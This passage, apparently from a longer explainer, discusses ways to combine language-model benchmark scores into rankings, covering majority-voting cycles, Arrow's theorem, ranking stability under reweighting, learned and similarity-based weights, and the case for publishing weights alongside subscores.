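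Majority voting meets the last condition, since it compares two models at a time and picks the one that wins on more axes. But it can produce a cycle, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives this example from HELM's results for formal logic questions. The best figure is the highest for accuracy and the lowest for time and length.

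| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Majority voting across these three criteria therefore can't rank the models.

Most people would easily choose GPT-4 here, because it is 25 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5 and its disadvantages are less than a tenth of a second and a fraction of a byte. Majority voting ignores the sizes of these gaps. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that ignore them, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) also points out, so it doesn't apply to a weighted mean of scores. With fixed weights, the order of two models on a weighted mean depends only on their own scores, so adding a third model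 can't change it.

A weighted mean works only if someone decides how to compare gaps on different axes, such as how many seconds a percentage point of accuracy is worth. Zhang and Hardt (2024) note in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that putting all the tests on the same scale doesn't fully solve this. If points are easier to gain on one test than another, progress on the easier test raises the average more. So Arrow's theorem shows that an evaluator who switches to rankings still has to make a judgement, not that composites are meaningless.

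Circles are also less common than the theorem might suggest, because real axes don't rank models in every possible way. Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 small sets of models on 57 subjects with every combination of three to six measures. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so in every case with three measures of accuracy, but in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. When they searched the full list of models, they found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects, so longer leaderboards are more likely to contain one.

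One proposal is to publish a full ranking only where majority voting produces one. Otherwise, the evaluator names a single winner if one model beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator publishes a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. In a test on 80 machine learning datasets from OpenML, none of them about chat, 40 had a full ranking, 21 more had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that left out at least one model. This approach seems sensible for measures that only give an order, but it discards useful information when the sizes of the gaps between models are meaningful.

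### Varied tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily someone could change a benchmark's ranking without changing how any test ranks the models. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use mean win rate, including several for image generators.

For benchmarks that average scores, the researchers imagined replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test but keeps their expected order, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as lowering the test's weight. They then searched for the mixture of correct and random answers that would change the overall ranking most. For benchmarks that use mean win rate, they searched for the weaker models that, if added, would most change the order of the top fifth.

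Benchmarks whose tests disagreed more about the order of the models had less stable rankings. The correlation between disagreement and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. Some of this relationship is inevitable, because no set of positive weights can change the order if every test ranks the models identically. The correlations may include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tests and one with random scores, which would make the relationship look stronger.

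Zhang and Hardt tested how much changing the weights of the Open LLM Leaderboard's six fairly different tests could change the ranking of its top 100 models. Even when no test could lose more than half its weight, the worst set of weights reversed the order of 13% of the model pairs and moved one model about 45 places. A computer searched for these worst cases, and an evaluator choosing weights in good faith would probably change the ranking much less. But a company that wanted to argue for its own model could do the same search.

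These results mean that a composite of similar tests gives a stable ranking but gains little from the extra tests. When the tests are very different, the total depends heavily on the weights, and separate scores are most likely to be worth publishing. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' free software package *BenchBench* (2024) lets evaluators make these measurements on their own benchmarks.

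### Learning weights from data

Some researchers have tried to calculate weights instead of choosing them. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave each of about 21,000 benchmark questions its own weight. They started with a ranking of models by helpfulness or honesty and looked for weights that would reproduce it. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, defining a model's score as the weighted sum of its results on the questions.

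The weights were learned from smaller models and tested on models with 70 billion parameters or more. The benchmarks put 54% of pairs of models in the same order as the helpfulness ranking with equal weights, barely better than guessing, and 78% with the learned weights. Using only the task that best matched the ranking gave 68%, so much of the improvement came from using relevant questions.

However, the helpfulness ranking came from a reward model, a language model trained to predict human ratings, rather than directly from people. With a different reward model, the learned weights got only 62% of pairs right. The method normally needed results from around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty well-chosen models could be enough, but the researchers found no way to identify them in advance. They also acknowledge that if a reliable ranking by helpfulness already exists, it isn't clear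 why anyone needs the benchmark. The formula also allows negative weights, which can be hard to defend because a model could lose points for answering a question correctly.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, address the problem of similar tests counting several times. They use a language model to measure how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are, then calculate:

Weight of a benchmark = 1 / (sum of its similarities to every benchmark, including itself)

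Identical descriptions have a similarity of 1, and very different ones are close to 0. A benchmark unlike any other therefore gets a weight of 1, while two copies of the same benchmark get 1/2 each, so together they count as one. In the just-eval-instruct example, this would largely undo the effect of splitting depth in two if the two new axes had similar descriptions.

The method was tested on 148 benchmarks and 354 model versions, using scores that developers had published. Adding copies of existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new ones. But the new weights were no better than equal weights at predicting rankings on benchmarks left out of the calculation. The new weights protect a ranking against duplicates, which is useful when developers choose what to report. They don't measure importance, so an obscure benchmark with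 an unusual description gets more weight than a widely used one with many imitators.

The right weights may also differ from prompt to prompt, since originality matters more in a poem than in a bug report. In *SaMer*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads the prompt, picks the relevant axes from a list of 42 and gives each a weight. It then scores the response on those axes and adds up the weighted scores. The weights depend only on the prompt, so two models answering the same question are scored with the same weights. Readers can also see which axes decided the result.

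Feng and colleagues set up the judge with 36 kinds of task, and three graduate students chose the relevant axes for each. GPT-4o then compared about 135,000 pairs of responses on those axes, and the judge learned its weights from overall preferences between the same responses. If the people and models that supplied those preferences liked confident answers too much, the weights would probably reflect that. An evaluator who learns weights from data adopts the values of whoever supplied the data, which may be better than relying on one evaluator's guess but isn't neutral.

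### Stated and unstated weights

People who favour composites can reply that readers of a profile still have to combine its scores to choose a model. Anyone who compares the six scores of Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat and picks Llama for its safety has implicitly given safety a weight of more than 15%, if they care about the other five axes equally. Someone who picks Vicuna because it wins four axes to two has used majority voting and ignored the sizes of the gaps. These private weights are hard to check, and readers can adjust them without noticing to favour a model they already like. The weights of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are public, so a buyer who disagrees with them can calculate a different total.

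This is a good argument for publishing the weights, but readers can apply their own weights only if the evaluator also publishes the subscores. Publishing weights doesn't help with a holistic rating like Arena's, where voters never state their weights and the mix of prompts acts as another set of weights that nobody chose.

An evaluator who publishes both an overall score and separate scores can also show how much the weights matter when choosing between two models. In 9 of the 21 pairs among the seven tuned models, one model is at least as good as the other on every axis, so it can't rank lower under any set of positive weights. For the other 12 pairs, the evaluator can publish the weight at which the order changes. Mistral-7b-Instruct scores 0.01 points higher on safety than the March version of GPT-4, but it would rank above GPT-4 overall only if safety counted for more than about 98%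 of the score. Few buyers would need to consider a weight that high, but many could reasonably disagree about whether safety should count for 10% or 20%, and that difference determines whether Vicuna or Llama ranks higher.
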